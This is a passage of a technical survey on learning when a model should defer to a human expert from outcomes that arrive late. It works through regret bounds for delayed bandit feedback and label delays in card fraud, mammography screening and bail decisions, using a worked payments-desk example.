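# Late Outcomes in Online Learning of Human-AI Deferral

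## Deferral, online learning and the late outcome

A deferral system divides decisions between a machine-learning model and a human expert. The model receives every case. A deferral rule then either accepts the model's answer or passes the case to the expert, whose answer becomes the decision. On some online platforms, for example, an algorithm filters out posts that are easy to recognise as inappropriate, and human moderators screen the rest. Researchers have studied the same division of labour for fraud review, medical diagnosis and bail decisions.

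To divide the work well, the system needs to know who is more often right on which cases. It learns this from outcomes, the events that settle whether a decision was correct, such as a biopsy result or a chargeback (a bank's reversal of a card payment that the cardholder disputed). Outcomes often arrive weeks or months after the decision, so the system has to keep assigning new cases before it knows whether many recent decisions were correct.

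### The deferral rule

The decision to defer a case should depend on how well the expert would handle it, as well as on how unsure the model is. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) made this argument in *Predict Responsibly* and proposed a method they called learning to defer. Their example is a model that detects melanoma but does badly on the non-pigmented kind. If the doctor is even worse at those cases, the patient is better off with the model, even though it is unsure. An older approach, rejection learning, applies a fixed penalty each time the model declines to answer, so it does not account for the doctor's accuracy. Madras and colleagues proved that rejection learning is the special case of learning to defer in which the expert's loss is the same on every case, as it would be for an expert who never errs.

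The best possible rule has a short form, which Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived for the situation where all errors cost the same. Let x be what the model can see of a case, y the true answer and m the expert's answer. The rule hands the case to the expert when

P(m = y | x) ≥ max over k of P(y = k | x).

The left side is the expert's chance of being right on cases that look like x. The right side is the probability of the most likely answer k, which is the best chance of being right that any model could have from x alone. In practice, a system replaces the right side with its model's estimated chance of being right. The left side can be larger even when the model is as good as it could be, because the expert may also know things that x leaves out, for instance from a phone call to the cardholder.

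Consulting an expert usually costs something. If that cost is c(x), measured as a fraction of the cost of one error, the left side becomes P(m = y | x) − c(x). If the expert is right 94 percent of the time and the model 90 percent, the expert is then worth calling only if the call costs no more than 0.04 times the cost of an error.

Training the model first, then estimating both probabilities and comparing them, can go wrong. Mozannar and Sontag constructed an example in which the cases fall into two groups, the expert is perfect on the larger one, and the model can only draw a straight line between the classes. A model trained alone has to fit both groups with that one line and is likely to separate the classes in neither. If it is trained together with the deferral rule, it can leave the larger group to the expert and fit the smaller one properly.

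All of this treats the expert's accuracy as a constant. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, let it vary, and their rule hands over case x at time t when

P_t(m_t = y | x) ≥ max over k of P(y = k | x).

Only the expert's side carries the subscript t, because the paper assumes that the task stays the same. Its example is a radiologist who tires over a shift of ten hours or more and recovers for a while after lunch. The same X-ray might go to her at nine in the morning and to the model at noon. Expert drift is this kind of change over time in an expert's chance of being right on the same kind of case.

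### From a fixed dataset to a stream of cases

Most early work on deferral learned the rule from a finished dataset. Mozannar and Sontag trained on triples (x, y, m) consisting of a case, its true answer and the expert's answer. Such triples are expensive to collect. Fraud detection had no public set of them until *FiFAR* (Alves, 2023) released one on bank-account fraud, whose 50 analysts are synthetic. In a dataset of this kind, the outcome and the expert's answer for each case are available before training starts, whether or not a deployed rule would have consulted the expert on that case.

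An online system starts without a record of past cases to learn from. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (2025) calls this a cold start. The learner decides in each round whether to call the expert, and becomes more competent as it goes. Each assignment therefore settles a case and also determines what evidence the system will have later. If the system stops sending some kind of case to the expert, it also stops learning how well the expert handles that kind of case.

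How much the system can learn from a case depends on what it observes afterwards. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several arrangements. Under full information, the system sees the loss of every available option, including experts it did not consult. Under bandit feedback, it sees only the loss of the option it chose. In a middle arrangement, the outcome always appears, but an expert's answer exists only if the system requested it. In weather forecasting, for example, tomorrow's temperature becomes public no matter who forecast it, but a forecaster who was not consulted leaves no forecast to check. The system can then assess the model on every case, but can assess an expert only on cases where it consulted that expert.

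Feedback can be even scarcer when it appears only for some actions, which is called selective feedback. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026), a language model answers queries and only an expert's review reveals the truth, so the system learns nothing from a query when it accepts the model's answer. If the first few reviews happen to make the model look better than it is, the system stops deferring and never gets the reviews that would have corrected this impression. Fraud teams face a version of this problem when an alert model screens cases and analysts review only those it flags, a set-up that *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) describes as common. The analysts' track record then covers only the flagged cases.

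### Regret, and a changing pool of experts

The usual measure of an online learner is its regret, which is its extra loss compared with a stated benchmark. The standard benchmark, also used in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013), is the best single strategy in hindsight. If a system makes 75 errors on 1,000 cases and the best fixed deferral rule would have made 60 on them, its regret is 15. The important property is how regret grows with the number of rounds, T. If it grows more slowly than T, the average regret per case shrinks towards zero, and the system ends up doing about as well as the benchmark. When the underlying probabilities do not change, good algorithms achieve regret of about √T (*Tracking the Best Expert in Non-stationary Stochastic Environments*, 2017).

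When an expert's accuracy can change, low regret is hard to interpret without knowing the benchmark. Suppose an expert is right 98 percent of the time in the morning and 82 percent in the afternoon, while a model is right 90 percent of the time all day. Always asking the expert gives 90 percent accuracy over the day, and so does never asking. Asking the expert in the morning and using the model in the afternoon gives 94 percent. A system that never switches therefore has no regret against either constant choice, but it makes four fewer correct decisions per hundred than the best choice at each moment. If the hour is part of x, a fixed rule can also switch at noon, and the difference between the benchmarks disappears.

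Reid and colleagues (2024) treated online deferral with one expert as a bandit problem with two arms, the model and the expert, and a limited budget for consultations, according to *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025). In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, presented at the statistics and machine learning conference AISTATS, Montreuil, Dang and colleagues (2026) introduced the first online deferral algorithm to combine multiclass classification, bandit feedback and a pool of experts that changes over time. The algorithm's regret grows as T^(2/3) in general and as √T under a low-noise condition.

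In each round, a case arrives with a list of available experts. The algorithm scores every possible answer and every available expert, and usually takes the action with the highest score. Occasionally it picks an action at random, so that it keeps learning about options that currently look poor. It then observes whether the chosen action was right, plus the cost if it consulted an expert, and adjusts its scores before the next case. In the general version, the share of random picks falls as t^(−1/3). Over T rounds, this gives on the order of T^(2/3) random picks, so exploration alone can account for regret of that size.

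At 100 cases a day, a year of work gives T = 36,500 cases. T^(2/3) is then about 1,100 and √T about 190, which is 3.0 and 0.5 extra errors per hundred cases. These figures illustrate only how the guarantees depend on T, since the guarantees also include constants that grow with the number of possible answers and experts.

The better rate, √T, also requires much more than "low noise" suggests. In the full version of the paper, Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) score each possible answer by its probability of being correct and each expert by one minus the expert's expected cost. The condition is that a single action holds at least 1 − 1/√T of the total score, which is nearly all of it, in every round. The answers' scores already sum to one and no expert can score more than one, so an expert never holds more than half the total. The √T guarantee therefore covers only streams on which answering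 directly is always best and the available experts are close to worthless. Dang and colleagues call the condition a theoretical regime and do not claim that their own test data meet it. The T^(2/3) rate applies to a system whose expert is worth consulting.

That general rate is measured against the best fixed deferral strategy, and its proof assumes that one fixed scoring rule does as well on the training loss as a new rule chosen for each round. The experiments are more encouraging. On 100,000 Reuters news articles, with three simulated experts whose subjects and availability shifted during the run, the experts the algorithm consulted were highly accurate on the cases it sent them.

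The protocol supplies feedback on the chosen action in every round, in time for the next decision, and neither regret rate accounts for the delayed feedback that late outcomes would cause.

### Label delay and pending cases

Label delay is the time from a decision to the arrival of its outcome. Work on data streams usually measures it from the arrival of the case instead, as *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024) does for fraud detection. The two definitions agree when the system decides immediately. The delay may be constant, vary randomly from case to case, or be infinite. *A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification* (2025) treats labels that never arrive as the extreme case of delay.

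A pending case is one that the system has decided but whose outcome has not arrived. The system must store what it saw and did in each pending case, because it can learn from the outcome only by matching it to that record. Joulani and colleagues count the pending cases. If one case arrives per round and the outcome of round s comes τ_s rounds later, the number pending at round t is the number of earlier rounds s for which s + τ_s ≥ t. With a constant delay of τ rounds, this number climbs to τ and stays there. With random delays drawn from one distribution, it averages at most the mean delay, and outcomes can arrive out of order.

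The outcome of a pending case can be learned by waiting, but some cases have outcomes that will never be observed, however long the wait. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) gives an example of each. Banks confirm a fraudulent chargeback only after weeks, whereas in credit underwriting the outcome appears only for accepted applicants, a problem known as selective labels.

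### The payments desk

Fraud operations seldom use a single cut-off. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) describes how they may approve payments with low fraud scores, block those with high scores and send the ambiguous ones to an analyst. The outcomes come later, through investigations, disputes and chargebacks.

A payments desk might see 100 ambiguous cases a day and use a deferral rule to assign each one to a model or an analyst. The model errs on 10 percent of these cases and the analyst on 6 percent. In the simplest version, these rates are the same for every kind of ambiguous payment and never change, the analyst answers on the same day however many cases come in, and her time costs nothing. If the desk knew the rates, it would send every case to the analyst and make 6 errors a day on average instead of 10. But it doesn't know them and has to estimate them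 from outcomes.

In the simplest version, every case gets a final outcome exactly 60 days after the decision, whether the desk approved or declined the payment. Payments decided on day 1 resolve on day 61, and until then the desk has no evidence about either decision-maker. By the close of day 60 it has 6,000 pending cases. From then on, 100 cases decided 60 days earlier resolve each day and 100 new ones join the queue, so 6,000 are always pending. Between 360 and 600 of these are likely to be mistakes, depending on how many the analyst decided, but nobody can yet tell which.

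When the outcomes arrive, the desk learns more about the model than about the analyst. It can record the model's answer on every payment, including those handed to the analyst, and check them all later, but it can check the analyst only on the payments she reviewed. This is the middle arrangement from the weather example, with a delay of 6,000 cases added.

Real desks violate nearly every one of these assumptions. Later sections relax them one at a time.

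## How outcomes arrive in fraud, medicine and criminal justice

Real outcomes rarely arrive on a fixed schedule like the payments desk's 60 days. Some change after they arrive, and many decisions never get an outcome. Which of these problems a deferral system faces depends on the event that produces the label, and a stolen card, a missed tumour and a new arrest become known in quite different ways.

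### Card fraud

The analyst decides whether to approve or decline a payment. If she approves a fraudulent one, her team can learn of it in several ways. An investigator may examine the payment and reach a verdict within days. The cardholder may report an unfamiliar charge to the bank, which may then start a chargeback.

Some fraud victims report within the hour and others take days. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026), a simulator of fraud on Brazil's instant payment system Pix, bases its reporting delays on the central bank's complaint statistics. In the simulator, 35 percent of reports follow a fast pattern with a median delay of 20 minutes, and the rest a slow one with a median of 120 hours. The two patterns are modelling assumptions, so they give only a rough idea of how victims behave. Pix customers have 80 calendar days to contest a transfer.

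Card networks allow more time. Visa's rules of April 2024 give the cardholder's bank 120 calendar days from the processing date to dispute an online or telephone payment as fraud. Mastercard's *Chargeback Guide Merchant Edition* (2023) sets the same limit for payments the cardholder did not authorise, except within mainland China. There, the bank must act between day 5 and day 90.

A dispute about goods can start much later, because the time limit may start on the day the customer received them or expected to. Visa caps several such disputes at 540 days after processing. *Dispute timeframes*, a guide from the payment processor Adyen, mentions pre-orders and travel as typical cases. These customers made the payment themselves, so a fraud desk that treats every chargeback as fraud will learn from some very late labels that have nothing to do with stolen cards.

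The time limits give only the maximum delay for a label, so typical delays have to be measured. *TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on fraud models at the payments company Ant International, reports the delays measured for payments made in April and May 2026. The percentages below are shares of the labels that had arrived by 26 October.

| Days | Chargebacks | Fraud chargebacks and bank-reported fraud combined |
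|---|---|---|
| 30 | 64.1% | 65.5% |
| 60 | 85.3% | 85.7% |
| 90 | 94.4% | 93.9% |
| 120 | 99.4% | 98.3% |

Almost all chargebacks arrived within 120 days, as expected from the card networks' time limits. Adding the fraud that banks reported did little to make labels arrive sooner, and it lengthened the tail. It took 135 days for 99 percent of the combined labels to arrive, compared with 119 days for chargebacks alone. The timing was also steady between April and May payments, with the share of chargebacks received by day 60 differing by only 0.03 percentage points.

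These percentages are slightly too high because the total excludes labels that arrived after 26 October. The label for a payment made on 31 May had only 148 days to arrive. The effect is probably small for chargebacks, since few arrive after day 120.

A group's maturity is the share of its eventual adverse events that has already been observed. At Ant International, maturity at day 60 was about 85 percent. If the payments desk kept its 60-day wait and its frauds followed the same timetable, it would record about one in seven of its approved frauds as good payments.

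Even after a chargeback, it may be unclear whether the purchase was fraudulent. Under Mastercard's rules, the merchant's bank generally has 45 days to contest the chargeback with evidence, for example that the cardholder took part in the purchase. According to Visa's June 2024 guidelines for merchants, a common cause of fraud disputes is a merchant name so unclear that the customer does not recognise a genuine purchase. The dispute then counts as an error by the analyst who correctly approved the purchase.

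Some fraud also never leads to a fraud chargeback. Mastercard does not allow one for a properly authenticated online payment, or once a bank has submitted more than 15 on the same account. Some cardholders never check their statements. An approved payment that has passed day 120 without a dispute is very probably legitimate, but the desk cannot be certain.

### Declined payments

Unlike the approved payments discussed so far, a declined payment moves no money, so nobody can dispute it and the desk never learns whether it was fraudulent. This is the selective-labels problem, which also arises in credit underwriting. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, concluded that learning to defer cannot handle this problem, because the method needs true answers to judge the human against.

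The missing labels can reverse the ranking of the two decision-makers. Suppose that the analyst's 6 errors per hundred cases are 4 approved frauds and 2 declined good payments, while the model's 10 are 3 approved frauds and 7 declined good payments. However long the desk waits, it will receive chargebacks only for the approved frauds, so it will count 4 errors per hundred for the analyst and 3 for the model. A deferral rule that learned from chargebacks would give the cases to the model, and the desk would make 4 more errors per hundred.

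The desk can recover part of the missing evidence by recording the model's answers on payments the analyst reviews, but it can check those answers only on payments she approves. If she approves a payment that the model would have declined, and no dispute follows, the desk can count the model's answer as a false alarm. If she declines a payment that the model would have approved, the desk never learns which of them was right.

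Another approach, which Leitão and colleagues suggest, is to compare decision-makers on two counts that remain visible, the payments they decline and the frauds they let through. If 20 of every hundred ambiguous payments are fraudulent, the analyst in the example declines 18 of every hundred and the model declines 24. The model declines a third more payments to stop one extra fraud, so the desk should be suspicious of the model's better chargeback record. When two decision-makers decline the same number of payments from similar cases, the one who lets through less fraud must also be turning away fewer good customers.

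The condition that the cases be similar is hard to meet. Leitão and colleagues point out that analysts do not review a random sample of payments. They might see only the most difficult 5 percent. A raw comparison between the analysts and the model then favours the model because its cases are easier.

In *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams*, Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2023) learn from records of which action someone took and what reward followed, instead of from true labels. The usual correction is to give more weight to actions that were rarely taken. If a fraud desk approved one in five payments of some kind, each approved payment counts as five. The correction fails if the desk declined every payment of that kind, because there are no approved payments to weight.

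For such cases, Gao and colleagues propose a variant that treats consistent human decisions as a sign of expertise. This is reasonable if the analysts all decline a pattern because they know it well, but if they share a mistaken belief, the system will copy it and no chargeback will reveal the error.

In a simulation, researchers can know whether a transfer was fraudulent even if it was blocked. Zeimarani and colleagues record this for every simulated transfer, so they can count mistaken blocks that a bank would never discover.

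### Breast screening

A radiologist who reads a screening mammogram decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. If she is recalled, more imaging and, where necessary, a biopsy usually show within days or weeks whether she has cancer. If she is not recalled, she has no further tests, and a cancer the radiologist missed may cause symptoms before the next screening or be found then. Sweden invites most women for screening every one and a half to two years, and Britain every three.

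The Swedish MASAI trial used the rate of interval cancers to judge AI-supported screening. Gommers and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, counted as interval cancers the primary breast cancers that screening had not detected and that doctors diagnosed between two screening rounds or within two years after the last scheduled round.

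The trial enrolled 105,915 eligible women between April 2021 and December 2022, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The results appeared on 31 January 2026, more than three years after the last woman joined. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with standard reading by two radiologists.

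With about 53,000 women in each group, those rates correspond to roughly 82 and 93 cancers. The trial was designed to test whether AI support was no worse, and the results met that criterion. Such a label provides little information about any one expert. At the standard rate, a radiologist who read 5,000 mammograms would have about nine interval cancers among them, and would learn of the last ones two years later.

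#### Verification bias

Verification bias arises when a test's result determines who gets the definitive check. In screening, only recalled women get this check, so early data make the readers look better than they are.

In MASAI's standard group, screening had a sensitivity of 73.8 percent (the share of cancers it caught) and a specificity of 98.5 percent (the share of women without cancer whom the readers did not recall), according to a summary from the medical reference service epocrates. Together with the 93 interval cancers, this sensitivity implies that screening found about 262 cancers. Two months after screening, nearly every known cancer was one of those 262, all of which the readers had flagged. A hospital that calculated sensitivity then would have got a figure close to 100 percent.

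False alarms are discovered much sooner. A specificity of 98.5 percent means the readers recalled roughly 790 women who did not have cancer, and further tests cleared most of them within weeks. Adding the 262 cancers gives about 1,050 recalled women, or 2 percent of the group. The other 98 percent were only presumed to be free of cancer until the follow-up ended. The early labels would therefore include nearly all the unnecessary recalls and almost none of the missed cancers, so a system that learned from them alone would tend to favour whichever reader recalls fewer women.

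Payment reviewers learn which of the payments they approved were fraudulent, but not which of those they declined were legitimate. Declining a payment prevents the event that would have produced the label, whereas a tumour usually keeps growing whatever the radiologist decides. Waiting can therefore recover many of the missing labels in medicine, but not those for declined payments.

Interval cancers are an imperfect record of what readers missed. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) notes that some went unnoticed at screening while others are newly developed. A tumour that developed after screening is not evidence against the reader. Conversely, a slow-growing tumour that one radiologist missed and another found at the next round does not count as an interval cancer. To judge individual readers, someone has to go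 back to the old images and decide what was visible, which adds another human opinion.

MASAI also divided the work differently from a deferral system. The AI sorted examinations into those for one radiologist and those for two, and it helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas. The interval cancers therefore measure how well the AI and radiologists performed together, so they cannot show whether the AI or a radiologist would have done better alone on a given image.

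### Bail and release from prison

A judge at a bail hearing decides whether the defendant goes home or stays in jail until the case is over. The adverse outcome is a missed court date or a new arrest, either of which can occur at any time until the case closes. Parole boards make a similar decision about prisoners. They and the makers of risk-assessment tools usually use a new arrest within two or three years as the label.

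The US Bureau of Justice Statistics followed people who left state prisons in 30 states in 2005. Police rearrested 43 percent of them within one year, 68 percent within three years and 77 percent within five. In a later group, who left prisons in 34 states in 2012, police rearrested 62 percent within three years and 71 percent within five. In both groups, about seven-eighths of the people rearrested within five years were first rearrested within three.

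The share arrested kept growing after five years and reached 83 percent when the Bureau extended the first study to nine. An arrest can come at any time, whereas card disputes have a deadline after which the desk can treat outcomes as final. The length of the follow-up is therefore a choice, and a person with no arrest after three years counts as a success only under a three-year definition. These figures describe people leaving prison, many after long sentences, and should not be read as rates for defendants on bail.

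Leitão and colleagues note that rearrest can take place only if the judge first grants bail. Detained defendants are like declined payments, because nobody learns what they would have done. A judge may read in the newspaper about someone they wrongly released, but gets no such correction after wrongly detaining someone.

Released defendants are also a poor guide to the risk of those who were detained. Suppose that 100 defendants look identical on paper. The judge releases the 60 who seem reliable in court, and police later arrest 12 of them, or 20 percent. If 16 of the 40 detained defendants, or 40 percent, would have been arrested after release, the rate for all 100 would have been 28 percent. A model trained on the released group would predict 20 percent for everyone. It would underestimate the risk of the defendants the judge had good reason to detain, and the judge would seem needlessly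 strict by comparison.

#### Rearrest and reoffending

Even for people who go free, an arrest is an imperfect sign of a new crime, because many crimes never lead to one. According to the Bureau's national survey of crime victims, police have learned of fewer than half of violent crimes in recent years, and they do not make an arrest in every case they know about. Someone can therefore commit several offences and still count as a success.

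The opposite error also happens, because police sometimes arrest people who have done nothing, and prosecutors drop some cases. An agency may also count an arrest for breaking a condition of release, such as missing an appointment, in the same category as an arrest for robbery.

These errors matter more because they don't affect everyone equally. The chance of arrest depends on where and how police work. If 40 percent of released defendants in each of two neighbourhoods commit a new offence, but police arrest half of those offenders in one and a quarter in the other, the rearrest rates will be 20 and 10 percent. A judge who mostly hears cases from the first neighbourhood will appear to make twice as many bad releases as a colleague in the second, although the two are equally good. A deferral system would learn to overrule the first judge more often, and more data of the same kind would reinforce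 this mistake.

Convictions are a stricter measure than arrests. They remove many unfounded cases, but they miss even more crimes and take longer. The Ministry of Justice in England and Wales, for instance, counts an offence committed during a one-year follow-up only if it leads to a court conviction or police caution within that year or the next six months. Slow courts can therefore lower the official reoffending rate.

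### Four label structures

Fraud, medicine and criminal justice share three kinds of labels, and each domain usually has more than one. A late but final label arrives after a delay and then doesn't change, as in the simplest version of the payments desk. A provisional label marks a case as negative because no one has reported an adverse event yet, so it may still change. Other labels are missing because the decision prevented anyone from observing the outcome, as when the desk declines a payment or a judge detains a defendant.

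When a label depends on someone's verdict, it is also delayed until that person reaches the case, so the wait grows with the workload. For Pix transfers, Zeimarani and colleagues describe a review limit of 30 minutes by day and 60 at night, after which a transfer still waiting for an analyst goes through. Its later outcome is not evidence about the analyst's judgement, because the analyst never reviewed it.

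| Label structure | Fraud | Breast screening | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late but final | Approved payment, once the time for disputes and challenges has passed | Biopsy result after a recall | Arrest record at the end of a fixed follow-up |
| Provisional | Approved payment with no dispute so far | Woman not recalled, with no cancer diagnosed so far | Released person with no arrest so far |
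| Missing because of the decision | Declined payment | Immediate further tests for a woman not recalled; later diagnosis fills only part of the gap | Detained defendant |
| Delayed by the review queue | Investigator's verdict | Specialist assessment and laboratory report after a recall | Conviction, which waits for a court date |

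## What a fixed delay costs when nobody's accuracy changes

The simplest version of the payments desk is a bandit problem with two options, the model and the analyst. The desk has to try both to find out which is better. Each case it gives to the worse one increases the expected number of errors by the difference between the two error rates, called the gap and written Δ. Here Δ is 10 − 6 = 4 percentage points, or 0.04 errors per case.

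The bandit framing counts every error made while learning, so it suits a desk that handles live payments, where an early mistake costs as much as a late one. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* rejects this framing for a different task, training an accurate deferral rule from few expert answers, because accuracy and the number of expert answers do not combine into one reward per choice.

Without any delay, the desk would rank the two options correctly about 98 times in 100 after about 370 outcomes for each, when the gap is twice the standard error of its estimate. At 100 cases a day, split evenly, collecting those outcomes would take just over a week and cause about 15 extra errors. The 60-day wait is eight times as long as this learning period.

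### Running an ordinary algorithm on late outcomes

Most bandit algorithms are designed to receive the outcome of one case before deciding the next. Joulani and colleagues described two ways to run such an algorithm on late outcomes without changing its internal workings.

One way is to run many copies, extending an idea of Weinberger and Ordentlich (2002). The system gives each new case to a copy that is not waiting for an outcome, or starts a new copy if all of them are waiting. That copy decides the case and then stays idle until the outcome arrives, so it always gets the outcome of its last case before deciding another. The system needs one more copy than the largest number of cases ever pending, so the payments desk needs 6,001.

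The copies do not share what they learn, and each would make only about six decisions in a year of 36,500 cases. If one copy's regret over T cases is at most f(T), the total regret of M copies is at most M × f(T/M). For the online deferral algorithm of Dang and colleagues, using 6,001 copies would raise the regret bound for the desk's year from about 1,100 errors to about 20,000, again ignoring constants.

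The other way needs only one copy of the algorithm. If error rates are fixed and delays don't depend on who was right, every outcome for the model is equally informative, so the algorithm can use them in whatever order they arrive. The system stores arriving outcomes in two queues, one for the model and one for the analyst. When the algorithm chooses the model, the system gives it an outcome from the model's queue, and the algorithm makes its next choice without using a real payment. If that queue is empty, the system sends real payments to the model until one of the model's outcomes arrives.

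Many algorithms start by trying each option once. At the desk, this would mean 60 days with one option and then 60 days with the other, because the second option's queue is still empty on day 61. The model gets 6,000 cases whichever goes first, which adds 0.04 × 6,000 = 240 errors. Joulani and colleagues proved that the regret added by queueing is at most the sum, over all options, of the option's gap times the largest number of its cases ever pending. The better option has a gap of zero, so only the model's pending cases count toward this limit.

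It is also possible to modify an algorithm directly. A well-known one, UCB1, gives each option a score equal to its average reward so far plus a margin that shrinks as outcomes accumulate, and picks the higher score. The delayed version calculates the scores from the outcomes that have arrived. With two options, its regret is at most

8 ln(T)/Δ + 3.5Δ + ΔG,

where G is the largest number of pending cases for the worse option. Over the desk's year the last term is at most 240, but the first is about 2,100, which is already more than the 1,460 extra errors from using the model all year. The whole guarantee becomes informative only after about 20 months. The formula is therefore a good guide to what the delay adds, and a poor forecast of the desk's total errors.

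### The cost of a wrong start

No algorithm can avoid the delay term entirely. At a second desk with the two error rates swapped, the model would be better by 4 points. The two desks would look identical for the first 60 days, so any method would treat them the same way. If it sent a share p of the cases to the model, it would make 240p extra errors at the first desk and 240(1 − p) at the second. The average is 120 whatever p is, so at least one desk would have 120 or more extra errors. Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues (2021) used the same reasoning in *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions* to prove a general lower bound.

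A desk that sends every case to the model at first makes the full 240 extra errors before any outcome can reveal the mistake, while one that alternates makes 120. By the end of day 68, the alternating desk has about 400 outcomes for each option and can usually tell which is better. By then it has sent the model 3,400 cases and made 136 extra errors, most of them because of the delay.

The desk makes these errors only once, so the delay adds to regret instead of multiplying it. The errors amount to 0.7 per hundred cases over the first year and would fall to 0.07 per hundred over ten years.

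In a deferral system, the starting option also affects what the desk can learn from the first outcomes, because it can check the analyst only on payments she reviewed. If the desk starts with the analyst, the outcomes that arrive from day 61 cover both her and the model, whereas if it starts with the model, they cover only the model. It might then send its first case to the analyst on day 61 and learn nothing about her until day 121. Starting with her is therefore the better way to gather evidence, although it would lead to 240 more errors at a desk where the model was more accurate.

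With many options, the choice of algorithm matters more. Lancewicki and colleagues showed that UCB's delay term can grow with the number of options, because the algorithm may stay with one poor option for a whole delay before moving on to the next. An elimination method avoids this by trying all remaining options equally and dropping one when the evidence against it is strong. In their simulation with 20 options, elimination overtook UCB once the delay reached about 200 rounds.

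### The worst case

All of this assumes that chance decides which cases go wrong, at fixed rates. A stricter analysis lets an adversary decide in advance, case by case, whether each option will be right. The benchmark is still the best single option over the whole period. Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and colleagues (2016), in *Delay and Cooperation in Nonstochastic Bandits*, proved that the lowest regret any algorithm can guarantee is then of order

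√((K + d)T),

if logarithmic factors are ignored. K is the number of options, d the delay counted in cases, and T the total number of cases. For the desk, K = 2, d = 6,000 and T = 36,500.

The d appears because an adversary can keep each option's result the same for a block of d + 1 cases and then choose new results for the next block. The first outcome from a block arrives only after the block is over, so the learner faces only T/(d + 1) separate decisions, each counted d + 1 times. Without delay, regret grows as the square root of the number of decisions, so the total is (d + 1) × √(T/(d + 1)), which equals √((d + 1)T). A year at the desk would contain about six such decisions. The K appears because the learner sees only the result of the option it chose, which leads to regret of order √(KT) even without delay.

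Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues reached this rate with an existing algorithm, Exp3, which picks options at random and lowers an option's probability whenever its losses arrive. The steps are small enough that no option's probability grows by more than a factor of 1 + 1/d per case, or about 2.7 over a full delay, so the algorithm's choices stay close to those it would have made with up-to-date outcomes. Running parallel copies gives a weaker guarantee, √((d + 1)KT), because the copies don't share what they learn. *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (2026) applies the idea of small steps to a wider class of problems. It splits the regret into the ordinary algorithm's regret without delay and a term for how far its predictions move while feedback is pending.

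For the desk, √((K + d)T) is about 14,800 errors. Always choosing the model adds only 1,460 errors over the year, so even the worst possible policy satisfies the bound, which makes it no use to the desk. The bound would fall below the errors added by always choosing the model only after 3.75 million cases, which would take more than a century. It is this loose because it also has to cover sequences much harder than a steady 4-point gap.

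The desk does not have to decide in advance which analysis applies. *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2022) presents a single algorithm with guarantees for both random and adversarial outcomes. Its guarantee for random outcomes is weak, with a term of d/(Δ ln K), or about 216,000 errors for the desk. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues, 2025) reduces the delay term to the average gap times the largest number of pending cases. For the desk that is 0.02 × 6,000 = 120 errors, the same as the lower bound from the two identical-looking desks, again ignoring constants.

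### Random, very long and unequal delays

Random delays cost little more than fixed ones with the same average. Joulani and colleagues showed that if delays come independently from one distribution with mean d, the largest number of pending cases over T rounds is on average at most

d + 2 ln(T) + √(4d ln(T)) + 1.

With a mean delay of 6,000 cases, this is about 6,520 cases over the desk's year. A wrong start then causes about 261 errors, up from 240.

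The mean can be misleading if a few outcomes take extremely long. Suppose half the desk's outcomes arrive after 10 days and half after a year. The mean delay is then 188 days, and up to 18,750 cases are pending, so the delay term would be 750 errors. But the desk does not need the slow half to compare its two options. Lancewicki and colleagues proved that regret is at most of order R/q + d(q), where R is the regret without delay and d(q) is the time by which a share q of the outcomes has arrived. The bound holds for every q at once, and the algorithm needs no information about the delays. With q = ½, d(q) is 10 days, or 1,000 cases. Multiplying by the gap gives about 40 errors, and learning takes twice as many cases. The desk can still learn if some outcomes never arrive, as long as those that do are a fair sample.

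In the adversarial setting, *An Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Bandits with Arbitrary Delays* (Zimmert and Seldin, 2019) replaces dT with D, the sum of all individual delays. It also shows that leaving the most delayed cases out of this sum can improve the guarantee, because each excluded case adds at most one error, whereas including it could add thousands of rounds to D. *A Best-of-both-worlds Algorithm for Bandits with Delayed Feedback with Robustness* (2023) adds this protection against very long delays to an algorithm that also has a guarantee for random outcomes.

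Delays may also differ between options. An investigator might settle the analyst's cases within a week, while the model's cases must wait 60 days for chargebacks. A system that tries both equally will have many more outcomes for the analyst. Lancewicki and colleagues proposed working in phases, with a quota of outcomes for each option. An option that has met its quota gets no more cases until the others have met theirs. In a simulation with ten options, outcomes arrived only a tenth of the time for the best option and always for the others. The phased method had lower regret than equal sampling because it kept using the best option while waiting for its outcomes.

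### Feedback that arrives only as totals

So far, each outcome could be matched to a decision. A finance department might instead report only how many errors were found each month, not which payments they were. The desk can work out which decisions a total belongs to if the delay is always exactly 60 days, but if delays vary, each total mixes decisions from many different days.

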